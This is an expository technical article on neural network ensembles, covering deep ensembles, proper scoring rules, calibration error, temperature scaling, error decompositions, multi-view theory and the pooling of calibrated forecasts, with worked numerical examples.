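# Neural network ensembles: calibration, uncertainty, concept drift and certified robustness

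## What an ensemble of neural networks is and how its predictions are scored

In machine learning, an ensemble is a group of models, called members, that do the same task and whose predictions are combined into one. When the members are neural networks, the combined prediction is usually a plain average. Practitioners build ensembles because the average tends to make fewer errors than a typical member, and because the spread among the members' predictions gives some idea of how far to trust the result. Lars Kai Hansen and Peter Salamon argued for ensembles of neural networks in 1990. The form that most researchers use today, the deep ensemble, dates from 2016.

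### Why two training runs give two different networks

A neural network classifier takes an input $x$, say a photograph, and computes one score for each of $K$ possible classes. These scores are the logits, $z_1, \dots, z_K$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p(y=k\mid x)=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Training adjusts the network's weights in many small steps, each lowering the error on a small batch of examples.

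Several parts of this process are random. The weights start from random values, the examples arrive in a shuffled order, and many training programs also crop or flip the images at random. A random seed controls each of these. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) reports that some low-level operations on graphics processors also give slightly different results from run to run. In the software library tested there, users can switch this variation off, which reduces speed by about 15%, but they cannot control it with a seed.

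Varying only the starting weights changes test accuracy nearly as much as varying every source of chance in training. Over 4,000 training runs of 64 passes through the data each, *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports a standard deviation in test accuracy of 0.158 percentage points in the first case and 0.160 in the second. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found that even an extremely small change to the weights early in training reliably makes two otherwise identical runs diverge, which explains why one source of chance is nearly enough. The same change has much less effect later in training.

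A spread of 0.16 points in overall accuracy is close to nothing, but two networks that are both right on 80% of the test images can still be wrong on different images. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) documents substantial disagreement between repeated runs of the same image classifier on three standard datasets. The disagreement was worse on misclassified images but also occurred on correctly classified ones. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, compared networks by their predictions and found that different random starts lead to quite different solutions, whereas snapshots from a single training run make much the same predictions even when their weights have moved a long way. An ensemble relies on these differences, because averaging five networks that compute the same function would give the same predictions as any one of them.

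### The deep ensemble recipe

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016; NeurIPS 2017) describes the following procedure.

1. Choose a training loss that is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. The usual loss for classifiers already qualifies.
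2. Set up $M$ networks of the same architecture, each with its own random starting weights. The default is $M=5$.
3. Train every network on the whole training set, each with its own shuffled order of examples. The runs do not interact, so they can go in parallel.
4. Optionally, add adversarial training. For each training input, compute the small change that most quickly raises the loss, $x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell)$, with $\epsilon$ at 1% of the input's range, and train on $x'$ as well as $x$.
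5. For a new input, average the predicted probabilities with equal weights:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m(y\mid x)$$

It is easy to make subtle mistakes when averaging the members' predictions. Suppose three members give a class the probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 in a two-class problem. Their average is 0.6. A majority vote would pick the same class but discard the uncertainty in the prediction. Averaging the logits and then applying softmax gives 0.64, which is slightly more confident. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) warn in their survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, that this choice shifts both confidence and calibration.

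Adversarial training helped on handwritten digits at every ensemble size, but on photographs of house numbers its benefit shrank as the ensemble grew. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues concluded that it is not strictly necessary, and Gillis and Trappenberg describe the method without it. Adversarial training smooths the predictions around the training points but does not guarantee anything about the worst case.

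According to the 2026 survey, ensembles still commonly have five members, and adding more brings diminishing returns. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found a similar pattern with networks that are now a decade old. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, their error fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five, but only to 18.7% with ten. An ensemble of five takes five times as much memory as one network and five times as much computation to train and run, so a separate body of research studies less demanding substitutes.

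### Predicting a number instead of a class

The recipe carries over to regression, where the answer is a number such as a house price. Each member then has two outputs: a mean $\mu_m(x)$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2(x)$, which stands for how noisy the answer is at that input. The training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability density that this normal distribution gives to the observed value $y$:

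$$\frac{\log\sigma_m^2(x)}{2}+\frac{(y-\mu_m(x))^2}{2\sigma_m^2(x)}+\text{constant}$$

A member that predicts too small a variance pays through the right-hand fraction, and one that predicts too large a variance pays through the logarithm. The combined prediction is a mixture of the $M$ normal distributions, whose mean and variance are

$$\mu_*=\frac{1}{M}\sum_m\mu_m,\qquad \sigma_*^2=\frac{1}{M}\sum_m\left(\sigma_m^2+\mu_m^2\right)-\mu_*^2$$

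The variance formula can be rearranged as the average of the members' variances plus the variance of their means. If two members predict 10 and 14, each with variance 4, the combined mean is 12 and the combined variance is $4+4=8$. The first 4 is the noise that both members predict, and the second comes from their disagreement.

The spread among members' predictions cannot replace a loss that makes each member account for noise. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained five networks to predict the release year of songs, using squared error alone and no predicted variance. Intervals based only on the spread of the networks' predictions should have held 80% of the true answers but held 20%.

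### Why every member gets all the data

Before deep ensembles, the standard way to make members differ was bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996. Each member trains on its own set of $N$ examples, drawn at random with replacement from the original $N$. The probability that a given example is never drawn is $(1-1/N)^N$, which approaches $1/e\approx0.37$ for large $N$, so each member sees about 63% of the distinct examples.

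Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their results worse, though they gave no figures. Their explanation is plausible. Bagging suits learning methods that would otherwise return the same model every time, but random seeds already make neural networks differ from run to run. Resampling also leaves each network with less than two thirds of the distinct training data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports results for language models that fit the point about seeds. Varying either the starting weights or the data order alone gave most of the benefit of ensembling, and varying the data order helped more.

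Bagging still helps keep predictions stable when a model is retrained on new data. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, measured how often a molecule's predicted label flips when a chemist retrains the model on a fresh sample. On nine chemistry datasets with between 304 and 4,658 training examples, 8.0% to 21.8% of test labels flipped between two retrainings, while overall accuracy changed by only 1.3 to 4.2 points. Bagging with five networks cut the flips by 40% to 54% without reducing accuracy. Five networks trained on one shared sample gave no consistent reduction.

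This does not overturn the 2016 finding, because stability under new data is a different goal from low error. Also, no model in the chemistry experiments trained on the full set, as members of a deep ensemble are meant to. The single networks and the same-data ensembles trained on one bootstrap sample, which held about 63% of the distinct examples, while the five bagged members together covered about 99%.

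### Log loss and the Brier score

A correct answer given 51% probability adds as much to accuracy as one given 99%. A scoring rule instead takes the predicted distribution and the actual outcome and returns a number, here a penalty, so lower is better. A rule is proper if, when outcomes follow a true distribution $q$, no prediction $p$ has a lower expected penalty than $q$. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also require that $q$ be the only prediction to reach that minimum.

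Some scoring rules look sensible but reward a forecaster for reporting something other than the true probability. Suppose the true chance of rain is 70%, and the penalty is the absolute difference between the forecast $p$ and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none). The expected penalty is $0.7(1-p)+0.3p=0.7-0.4p$, which is lowest at $p=1$, so the forecaster does best by forecasting rain with certainty.

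Log loss is proper. For $n$ predictions it is

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid x_i)$$

where $y_i$ is the true answer. The literature also calls it negative log-likelihood or cross-entropy. A true answer that had probability 0.9 costs 0.11, one at 0.5 costs 0.69, and one at 0.01 costs 4.6. There is no upper limit, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the total.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is proper too but bounded. For one prediction it is

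$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(p(y=k\mid x)-t_k\right)^2$$

where $t_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. With two classes, 0.9 on the right answer scores $0.1^2+0.1^2=0.02$, and 0.9 on the wrong answer scores 1.62. The worst possible score is 2. Some authors divide by $K$, so Brier scores from different papers are not always on the same scale. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues do divide. With that factor removed, their ImageNet score fell from 0.317 for one network to 0.280 for five, while log loss fell from 0.959 to 0.809. The ensemble's probabilities improved along with its accuracy.

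### Calibration and its most common measure

A proper score mixes two qualities: whether the stated probabilities are honest, and whether they separate easy cases from hard ones. Calibration isolates the honesty. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y}=Y\mid\hat{P}=p)=p\quad\text{for every }p\text{ between 0 and 1}$$

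where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $\hat{P}$ the confidence and $Y$ the true class. Of all predictions made at 80% confidence, 80% should be right.

A finite test set rarely has many predictions at exactly the same confidence, so the usual measure groups them. Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the $n$ predictions into bins $B_1,\dots,B_J$ by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and weights each gap by the bin's share of the predictions:

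$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{|B_j|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_j)-\mathrm{conf}(B_j)\bigr|$$

If a bin holds ten predictions, all at 90% confidence, and seven are right, its accuracy is 70% and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 20 points. In a test set of 100 predictions, this bin adds $0.1\times20=2$ points to the expected calibration error (ECE).

ECE depends on how the predictions are binned. Suppose half the predictions in a bin have confidence 82% and are right 88% of the time, while the other half have confidence 88% and are right 82% of the time. Both halves are off by six points, but the bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so its gap is zero. Narrower bins would reveal the error, but each would hold fewer predictions and give a noisier estimate. Gillis and Trappenberg list this sensitivity to binning as a known weakness.

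Even with perfect bins, a well-calibrated model can be uninformative. Suppose 30 of 100 patients have a disease. Model A gives every patient a 30% chance of being ill, so it predicts "healthy" with 70% confidence each time and is right for 70 of the 100. Its calibration is perfect, but its predictions don't help a doctor tell which patients are ill. Model B gives 30 patients an 80% chance, and 27 of them are ill. It gives the other 70 a 10% chance, and 3 of them are ill.

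| | Model A (base rate for everyone) | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 94% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.07 |
| Log loss | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | 0.42 | 0.12 |

ECE ranks the useless model first, but log loss and the Brier score both rank Model B far ahead, even though its probabilities are somewhat underconfident. A low ECE is therefore little evidence that a model is good unless it is reported with a proper score.

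### Temperature scaling

Poor calibration is often cheap to repair after training. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a single positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_T(y=k\mid x)=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

With logits of 3, 1 and 0, the top class has a probability of 0.84 at $T=1$ and 0.63 at $T=2$. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it. Changing the temperature doesn't change the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. Fitting $T$ means finding the value with the lowest log loss on held-out data, which takes a fraction of a second.

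In tests by Guo and colleagues, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of a 110-layer image classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, from 16.5% to 1.3%. It made no improvement on a collection of Reuters news articles, where ECE was already below 1%. Their broader claim that modern networks are badly calibrated described the networks of 2017, and Gillis and Trappenberg note that newer ones are often better calibrated from the start. Temperature scaling is still used as a baseline. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) applies it before comparing models, because general overconfidence or underconfidence can hide other differences between them. The method assumes that the held-out data resemble the data the model will be used on, and a temperature fitted on one kind of input can be wrong for another.

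## Why averaging lowers prediction error

The squared error of an averaged prediction is never larger than the average squared error of the individual predictions. This follows from algebra and holds for any set of numbers. The size of the reduction depends on how much the predictions disagree, and explaining that disagreement requires looking at how neural networks train.

### The squared-error decomposition

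Suppose $M$ members predict the numbers $f_1,\dots,f_M$ for an input whose true answer is $y$, and let $\bar f$ be their average. Each member's error splits into two parts:

$$f_m-y=(f_m-\bar f)+(\bar f-y)$$

Square both sides and average over the members. The cross term is $2(\bar f-y)$ times the average of $f_m-\bar f$, and that average is zero because deviations from a mean cancel. Rearranging what remains gives

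$$(\bar f-y)^2=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(f_m-y)^2-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(f_m-\bar f)^2$$

The ensemble's squared error equals the members' mean squared error minus the variance of their predictions. Krogh and Vedelsby proved this in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (1994) and called the variance term the ambiguity. Their result also holds for weighted averages if the weights are positive and sum to one.

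The variance term does not contain $y$, so it can be computed for unlabeled inputs. Since the left side cannot be negative, the members' mean squared error is at least as large as their variance. Strong disagreement therefore proves that the members have large errors on average, which is one reason researchers use disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Close agreement does not prove that the members are accurate, because they may all be wrong in the same way.

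Take three classifiers that give the true class the probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. A perfect prediction would be 1.

| | Probability of the true class | Squared error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.105 |
| Member 2 | 0.8 | 0.040 | 0.223 |
| Member 3 | 0.4 | 0.360 | 0.916 |
| Mean of the members' scores | | 0.137 | 0.415 |
| Ensemble | 0.7 | 0.090 | 0.357 |

The ensemble's squared error is 0.047 lower than the members' mean squared error, and this difference is the variance of the three probabilities, $(0.2^2+0.1^2+0.3^2)/3$. The same identity holds for the probability of every other class, and so for the Brier score.

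### From squared error to log loss

The decomposition holds only for squared error and a plain average. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, therefore say that people are mistaken when they cite it, as they often do, to explain why all ensembles work. Most classifiers are trained on log loss, which requires a more general argument.

That argument is Jensen's inequality. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. For a convex loss $\ell$, the loss of an average is at most the average of the losses:

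$$\ell\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m\right)\le\frac{1}{M}\sum_m\ell(p_m)$$

The inequality applies to log loss because the negative logarithm is convex. The difference between the two sides is the Jensen gap. For squared error, the gap is the variance. For log loss, it is the logarithm of the ratio of the arithmetic mean of the members' probabilities to their geometric mean, which is $\log(0.700/0.660)=0.058$ in the example.

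Unlike the variance, this gap depends on which class is the true one. If there are only two classes and the other one is correct, the same three members assigned the true class probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. The variance is still 0.047, but the Jensen gap is now 0.270. Calculating the reduction in log loss therefore requires labels when the ensemble averages probabilities. Wood and colleagues get a disagreement term that doesn't depend on the label by combining the members differently. For log loss, they use the normalised geometric mean of the probabilities, which for softmax classifiers amounts to averaging the logits.

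Mattei and Garreau (2023), in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, proved that an ensemble's expected loss never rises as members are added, as long as the loss is convex and no member is expected in advance to do better than another. For example, an ensemble of six is the average of the six ensembles of five formed by leaving out each member in turn, so Jensen's inequality applies again.

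### The best member and accuracy

Jensen's inequality bounds the ensemble's error by the average error of its members, so the best member can still beat the ensemble, as Member 1 does on both scores in the table. Averaging is still sensible when nobody knows beforehand which member will do best on a given input. However, leaving out a member that is reliably worse than the others can help. Krogh and Vedelsby showed that the best weight for such a member can be zero.

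Accuracy has no such guarantee, because classification error is not a convex loss. Suppose three members in a two-class problem assign the true class probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10. Two of the three are right, but the average is 0.40, so the ensemble is wrong, even though its log loss of 0.92 is lower than the members' mean of 1.17.

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet studied a related problem, majority voting by jurors. The majority of three independent jurors is right 64.8% of the time if each juror is right 60% of the time, but only 35.2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. Mattei and Garreau proved a similar result for averaged predictions, under some regularity conditions. Once the ensemble is large enough, adding members reduces classification errors on inputs where an infinitely large ensemble would be right and increases them where it would be wrong.

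They illustrated this with a small network that distinguishes melanomas from benign skin lesions. They formed the ensemble with dropout, which randomly switches off units in the network to produce varied predictions. As they averaged more predictions, log loss fell steadily, but accuracy showed no clear trend because gains on some images offset declines on others.

Averaging independently trained networks usually raises accuracy. Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is a Single Basin?*, trained ensembles of five 20-layer image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the members averaged 93.0% accuracy and the ensemble reached 94.4%. The figures were 73.4% and 78.2% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 55.4% and 62.9% on Tiny ImageNet, which is harder still.

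### How correlation limits the gain

The decomposition describes members that have already been trained. To see what further members would add, treat each member's prediction for an input as a random quantity with variance $\sigma^2$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between any two members. The variance of their sum consists of $M$ variances and $M(M-1)$ covariances, each equal to $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $M^2$ gives the variance of the average:

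$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar f)=\frac{M\sigma^2+M(M-1)\rho\sigma^2}{M^2}=\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{M}\right)$$

With $\rho=0.5$ and $M=5$, the bracket is $0.5+0.1=0.6$, so averaging removes 40% of the variance. Ten members would lower the bracket to 0.55, and adding more could never lower it below 0.5. Five uncorrelated members would lower it to 0.2.

For any $\rho$, the formula implies that five members give eight ninths of the variance reduction that ten would give. The ImageNet results that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues reported are very close to this ratio, with five networks lowering the error by 3.1 points and ten lowering it by 3.5. The match may be partly luck, since the formula describes variance and not classification error.

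The members of a deep ensemble share a training set and differ only in their random seeds. If both the training set and the seeds are redrawn, and $\rho$ is the correlation between members' errors, then $\rho\sigma^2$ is the part of the variance that comes from the data and $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$ is the part that comes from the seeds. Adding members trained on the same data reduces only the second part. This fits the chemistry experiments of Prastalo and Jablonka, where five networks trained on one sample did not consistently make predictions more stable when the sample changed.

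Averaging does not reduce bias, which is the difference between the truth and the average prediction of such networks over all possible training runs. If every member tends to underestimate house prices by 10%, so does the ensemble.

### Different starts, different solutions

The formula takes the correlation as given. One explanation for why it is below 1 involves the loss landscape, the training loss as a function of all the network's weights. Training moves the weights downhill on this surface into a region of low loss, called a basin. The different solutions that Fort and colleagues obtained from different random starts lie in different basins.

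Fort and colleagues found that the weights of two independently trained networks are almost at right angles to each other. That alone is weak evidence that the networks compute different functions, because reordering a layer's hidden units changes the weights without changing the function. They therefore compared predictions. For each network, they computed the share of test images it labeled differently from a reference network, and divided that share by the network's own error rate. Without this division, a poor network would look usefully different merely because it makes more mistakes.

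Fort and colleagues plotted disagreement against accuracy for independently trained networks and for networks sampled around a single trained solution by four methods, including dropout. The independent networks had a better combination of accuracy and disagreement than those sampled by any of the methods, and their advantage was larger on harder problems and with stronger networks. The researchers also tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Disagreement, measured by the Jensen-Shannon divergence (zero when all the predicted distributions are identical), was 0.384 between independent runs but only 0.153 between snapshots of one run.

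The straight line between two trained networks crosses a region of high loss, but researchers have found curved paths between them along which the loss stays low. The picture of separate valleys is therefore somewhat too simple. The predictions change along such a path even though the loss hardly does.

Lion and colleagues tested whether an ensemble needs several basins. They trained a network for part of its run, copied it, and finished training each copy with a different data order. Copies made after an early point in training stay in one basin, which can be checked by averaging their weights. On CIFAR-100, averaging the weights of a deep ensemble lowers accuracy by about 68 points, while averaging those of the copies does not lower it.

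In a second version, each copy also learned to match the predicted probabilities of a network from another basin. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation.

| CIFAR-100, five networks | Mean member accuracy | Ensemble accuracy | Gain from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 73.4% | 78.2% | 4.7 points |
| One basin | 73.5% | 75.9% | 2.4 points |
| One basin, with distillation | 75.3% | 77.6% | 2.2 points |

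Distillation made the individual networks better, but averaging them helped no more than before, as the last column shows, and the results on Tiny ImageNet follow the same pattern. This suggests a more modest reading than that of Lion and colleagues, who conclude that one basin holds enough variety for an ensemble that nearly matches a deep ensemble. The experiment shows that a single basin can hold a strong ensemble, but not that networks in one basin complement each other as well as independent ones do. The method also saves no work, because the networks from the other basins have to be trained first.

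### Multi-view theory

The landscape account describes where the networks end up but not what they have learned differently. To explain this difference, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) proposed in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* that many images contain several features that would each be enough to classify them. For example, a car can be recognised by its wheels, windows or headlights, and a network that has learned to use the wheels may never learn to use the headlights.

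Their thought experiment has two classes with two features each. Both features of the true class are present in 80% of the images, only the first in 10%, and only the second in the other 10%. A network quickly learns one feature per class, determined by chance, and can then classify 90% of the training images. These images now contribute almost nothing to the gradient, so little pushes the network to learn the missing features. It memorises the remaining 10% through noise specific to each image. Training accuracy reaches 100%, but test accuracy stays at 90%.

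A second network may learn the other feature. If each network independently learns either feature with probability $1/2$, the chance that five networks all learn the same feature for a class is $2\times(1/2)^5=1/16$. An ensemble that has learned both features of both classes can classify every image.

The formal version makes these assumptions:

- There are $K$ classes, where $K$ is large. Each class has two features, which are directions in the input space, all at right angles to one another.
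- An input consists of many patches. A few of them carry features, and the rest contain noise. No label is wrong.
- Both features of the true class are strong in most inputs. In a small share $\mu$ of inputs, the single-view ones, only one is strong.
- The classifier is a convolutional network with two layers. It trains by gradient descent on log loss from random starting weights.

Under these conditions, Allen-Zhu and Li proved that a single network almost certainly reaches perfect training accuracy and a test error between $0.49\mu$ and $0.51\mu$. It fails on the half of the single-view inputs whose strong feature it did not learn. They also proved that averaging the raw scores, not the probabilities, of a modest number of such networks lowers the test error to at most $0.001\mu$.

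They also proved that a single new network can reach the same $0.001\mu$ by distillation from the ensemble. The ensemble's probabilities contain information that the labels lack. If a car's headlights look slightly like a cat's eyes, the ensemble gives "cat" a little probability, and a network trained to reproduce that probability must learn the cat-eye feature too.

### Why random-feature models behave differently

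Older theory explained ensembles through models whose features are random and fixed, and in which training adjusts only the weights on those features. A well-known way to obtain such a model from a neural network is the neural tangent kernel. It replaces the network by a linear approximation around its starting weights $W_0$:

$$f(W_0+\Delta,\,x)\approx f(W_0,x)+\sum_i\Delta_i\,g_i(x)$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the change that training makes to weight $i$, and $g_i(x)$ is the slope of the output with respect to that weight before training. These slopes are the model's features, and they never change. Averaging ten such models helps because the ensemble has ten sets of features. If averaging helped real networks for the same reason, training the sum of all ten as a single model should work at least as well. Allen-Zhu and Li tried this with both kinds of model.

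| CIFAR-100 accuracy | Single model | Average of ten | Ten trained together as a sum | One model distilled from the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-feature model | 31.9% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 31.4% |
| 28-layer network | 76.4% | 81.1% | 73.2% | 79.0% |

For random-feature models, training their sum beats averaging them, and distillation fails because a single model lacks the features it would need. For real networks, averaging beats training the sum, and distillation works. Training the sum beat a single network by less than a point for the widest architectures in the study, but never came close to the ensemble. Allen-Zhu and Li infer that real networks could learn the missing features but normally stop before they do.

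### How well the theory fits real images

The proof concerns an artificial data distribution, so its relevance depends on whether photographs have a similar structure. Heat maps showed ten networks relying on different parts of the same cars. Allen-Zhu and Li also gave new networks only an eighth of the channels from an intermediate layer of a trained network. Single-network accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 76.1% to 70.8%, but ensemble accuracy fell only from 80.3% to 78.8%. The channels are evidently redundant, but they are not the same thing as separate features in an image, so this result supports the theory only indirectly.

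Ensembles generally did not improve accuracy on synthetic inputs drawn from bell-shaped distributions, which have no multi-view structure, even though the networks started from different random weights. Different starting weights are therefore not enough, and the data must also offer more than one way to reach the correct answer.

Allen-Zhu and Li also reject the idea that ensembles work by reducing variance, since test accuracy varied by only 0.1 to 0.4 points between their CIFAR-100 networks. But they confuse variance in overall accuracy with variance in individual predictions, which is what the formula for correlated members describes. Overall accuracy can be almost constant while the prediction for a particular image changes from run to run. In their thought experiment, about half of the networks correctly classify an image with only one feature. Multi-view theory is better understood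 as explaining where this variance in predictions comes from.

The theorem does not cover the effect of data order, because it assumes that every training step uses all the examples. Fort and colleagues found that random starting weights produced more disagreement than data order in image classifiers. For language models, however, varying the data order gave a larger benefit than varying the starting weights, which the theory does not explain.

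### Does more disagreement make a better ensemble?

Krogh and Vedelsby wrote, "We want the networks to disagree!", and many researchers have since designed training methods to increase disagreement. But Krogh and Vedelsby also required that the individual errors not rise, and their own experiment showed how hard this condition is to meet. They increased disagreement among five small networks by withholding a different 40 of the 200 training examples from each. This left the ensemble's error unchanged, and in other set-ups the error went up or down.

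In 2023, a much larger test came from Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*. They trained 574 ensembles of image classifiers, with three members on ImageNet and four on smaller datasets. All members of an ensemble trained together, with an extra term in the loss that rewarded or penalised disagreement. The study tried four measures of disagreement: the variance of the probabilities for the true class, two versions of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and the Jensen gap. With the Jensen gap, the training loss is

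$$\text{mean member loss}+\gamma\times\text{Jensen gap}$$

A negative $\gamma$ rewards disagreement, a positive one penalises it, and $\gamma=0$ gives ordinary training. At $\gamma=-1$, training minimises only the ensemble's loss.

The effect of rewarding or penalising disagreement depended on the size of the networks. Rewarding it improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks, such as an 8-layer residual network. It worsened 61% of 134 ensembles of larger networks, which had 11 to 161 layers, and had no significant effect on another 29%. Penalising disagreement harmed 56% of the small-network ensembles, but 74% of the large-network ones did as well as before or better. On ImageNet, an ordinary ensemble of three 18-layer networks scored 71.5%. A moderate reward for disagreement ($\gamma=-0.5$) lowered this to 71.1%, and a strong one ($\gamma=-0.9$) lowered it to 70.2%.

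Abe and colleagues trace the harm to predictions that are already confident and correct. Suppose three members all give the true class 0.98, for a log loss of 0.020. They can disagree much only if at least one becomes less confident, because there is almost no room above 0.98. If one member drops to 0.80, the mean member loss rises to 0.088. The Jensen gap offsets only 0.004 of this, so the ensemble's loss is 0.083, about four times what it was. Large networks make many such predictions, more than small ones do.

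Disagreement would still be useful if training could limit it to the inputs that the ensemble gets wrong, but that would require identifying those inputs. Instead, an ordinary ensemble already correctly classified most of the test images on which the reward increased disagreement the most.

Two further experiments support this explanation. In regression, predictions that are too high can cancel ones that are too low, and rewarding disagreement could help even ensembles of large networks. Rewarding disagreement also harmed large classifiers less when they were trained with label smoothing, which discourages very confident predictions by setting the target for the true class below 1. It is less clear why penalising disagreement sometimes helps large networks. Abe and colleagues suggest that it may imitate the lower variance of even larger models, but they did not test this.

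Members can sometimes disagree more without being individually worse, for example when an ensemble mixes architectures of similar quality. Abe and colleagues also built more than 1,000 mixed ensembles from independently trained networks. When member quality was equal, the mixed ensembles were usually slightly better than those with a single architecture. But the best ensembles consisted of the strongest networks, which disagreed very little. Among random forests, which average many decision trees, the best was instead the one whose trees disagreed most.

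The networks in this study were image classifiers designed between 1998 and 2017, so the size at which rewarding disagreement starts to do harm may be different for current models. In current models too, more disagreement lowers the ensemble's loss only if it rises by more than the members' mean loss does, so anyone who wants a more varied ensemble should measure both.

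## Calibration: when stated confidence matches accuracy

The disagreement that lowers an ensemble's error also lowers its confidence. Lower confidence improves calibration when the members are overconfident, but worsens it when they are already calibrated or underconfident. According to Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, almost all early tests used overconfident networks, which gave the impression that ensembling improves calibration by itself.

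### Why averaging lowers confidence

Suppose one member gives three classes the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The members' confidences are 0.7 and 0.6, which average 0.65. Their averaged prediction is 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, so the ensemble's confidence is 0.5. An ensemble's confidence cannot exceed the average confidence of its members, because no member gives the ensemble's chosen class more probability than it gives its own top class.

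For yes/no questions, Rahaman and Thiery give an exact formula. Let $p$ be the predicted probability of "yes", and let $t$ be 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. They define

$$D(p)=\mathbb{E}\left[(t-p)^2\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[p(1-p)\right]$$

The first term is the actual squared error, and the second is the squared error that would result if the stated probabilities were correct. $D$ is zero for a calibrated model, positive for an overconfident one and negative for an underconfident one. For the average $\bar p$ of $M$ members,

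$$D(\bar p)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_m D(p_m)-2V$$

where $V$ is the variance of the members' predictions, averaged over all inputs. One $V$ is the reduction in squared error that Krogh and Vedelsby derived. The other arises because averaging pulls the probabilities towards the middle, which raises $p(1-p)$. If every member is calibrated, $D(\bar p)=-2V$, so the ensemble is underconfident unless the members all make the same predictions.

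### The average of two calibrated forecasts

Statisticians studied this problem before deep ensembles existed. They call a weighted average of probability forecasts a linear pool. In *Combining probability forecasts* (2010), Ranjan and Gneiting proved that any linear pool that gives positive weight to two or more different calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) credits Stephen Hora with a similar 2004 proof for continuous quantities and traces related work on discrete events back to 1995.

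Consider a yes/no question with even odds. Two members each see their own signal, which is right 80% of the time, and the two signals err independently. Each member gives 80% to the answer that its signal points to, so both are perfectly calibrated. The probability that both signals are right is $0.8\times0.8=0.64$, and the probability that both are wrong is $0.2\times0.2=0.04$. When the members agree, the probability that they are right is therefore

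$$\frac{0.64}{0.64+0.04}\approx0.941$$

When the members agree, which happens 68% of the time, their average prediction is still 80%, which is 14.1 points too low. When they disagree, the other 32% of the time, the average is 50%, which is correct. The ensemble's ECE is therefore $0.68\times14.1=9.6$ points, although each member's is zero.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
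| One member | 80% | 0 | 0.500 | 0.320 |
| Average of the two | 80% | 0.096 | 0.429 | 0.262 |
| Average, then recalibrated | 80% | 0 | 0.374 | 0.235 |

Averaging made the calibration worse, but it improved both proper scores because the averaged forecast separates the cases where the signals agree from those where they conflict. Correcting the confidence improved the scores again. A temperature of 0.5 makes this correction exactly, turning 0.8 into $0.8^2/(0.8^2+0.2^2)=0.941$ and leaving 0.5 unchanged. Averaging the logits instead of the probabilities would not help, because the average of two equal logits is the same logit. Adding the logits would work here, because independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, and $4{:}1$ times $4{:}1$ is $16{:}1$.

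Ranjan and Gneiting proposed a different correction, the beta-transformed linear pool, which passes the average through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution. *Forecast combinations* (2022) explains that when the two parameters are equal and greater than 1, the transformation raises averages that are above 0.5 and lowers those that are below it. With both set to 3, it turns 0.8 into 0.942. Forecasters can fit the parameters by minimising log loss on past data. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) reports that they still use this method less than the plain average.

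In the same example, averaging would improve calibration if each member reported 94.1% confidence instead of 80%. Each member would be overconfident by 14.1 points, but their average would be perfectly calibrated.

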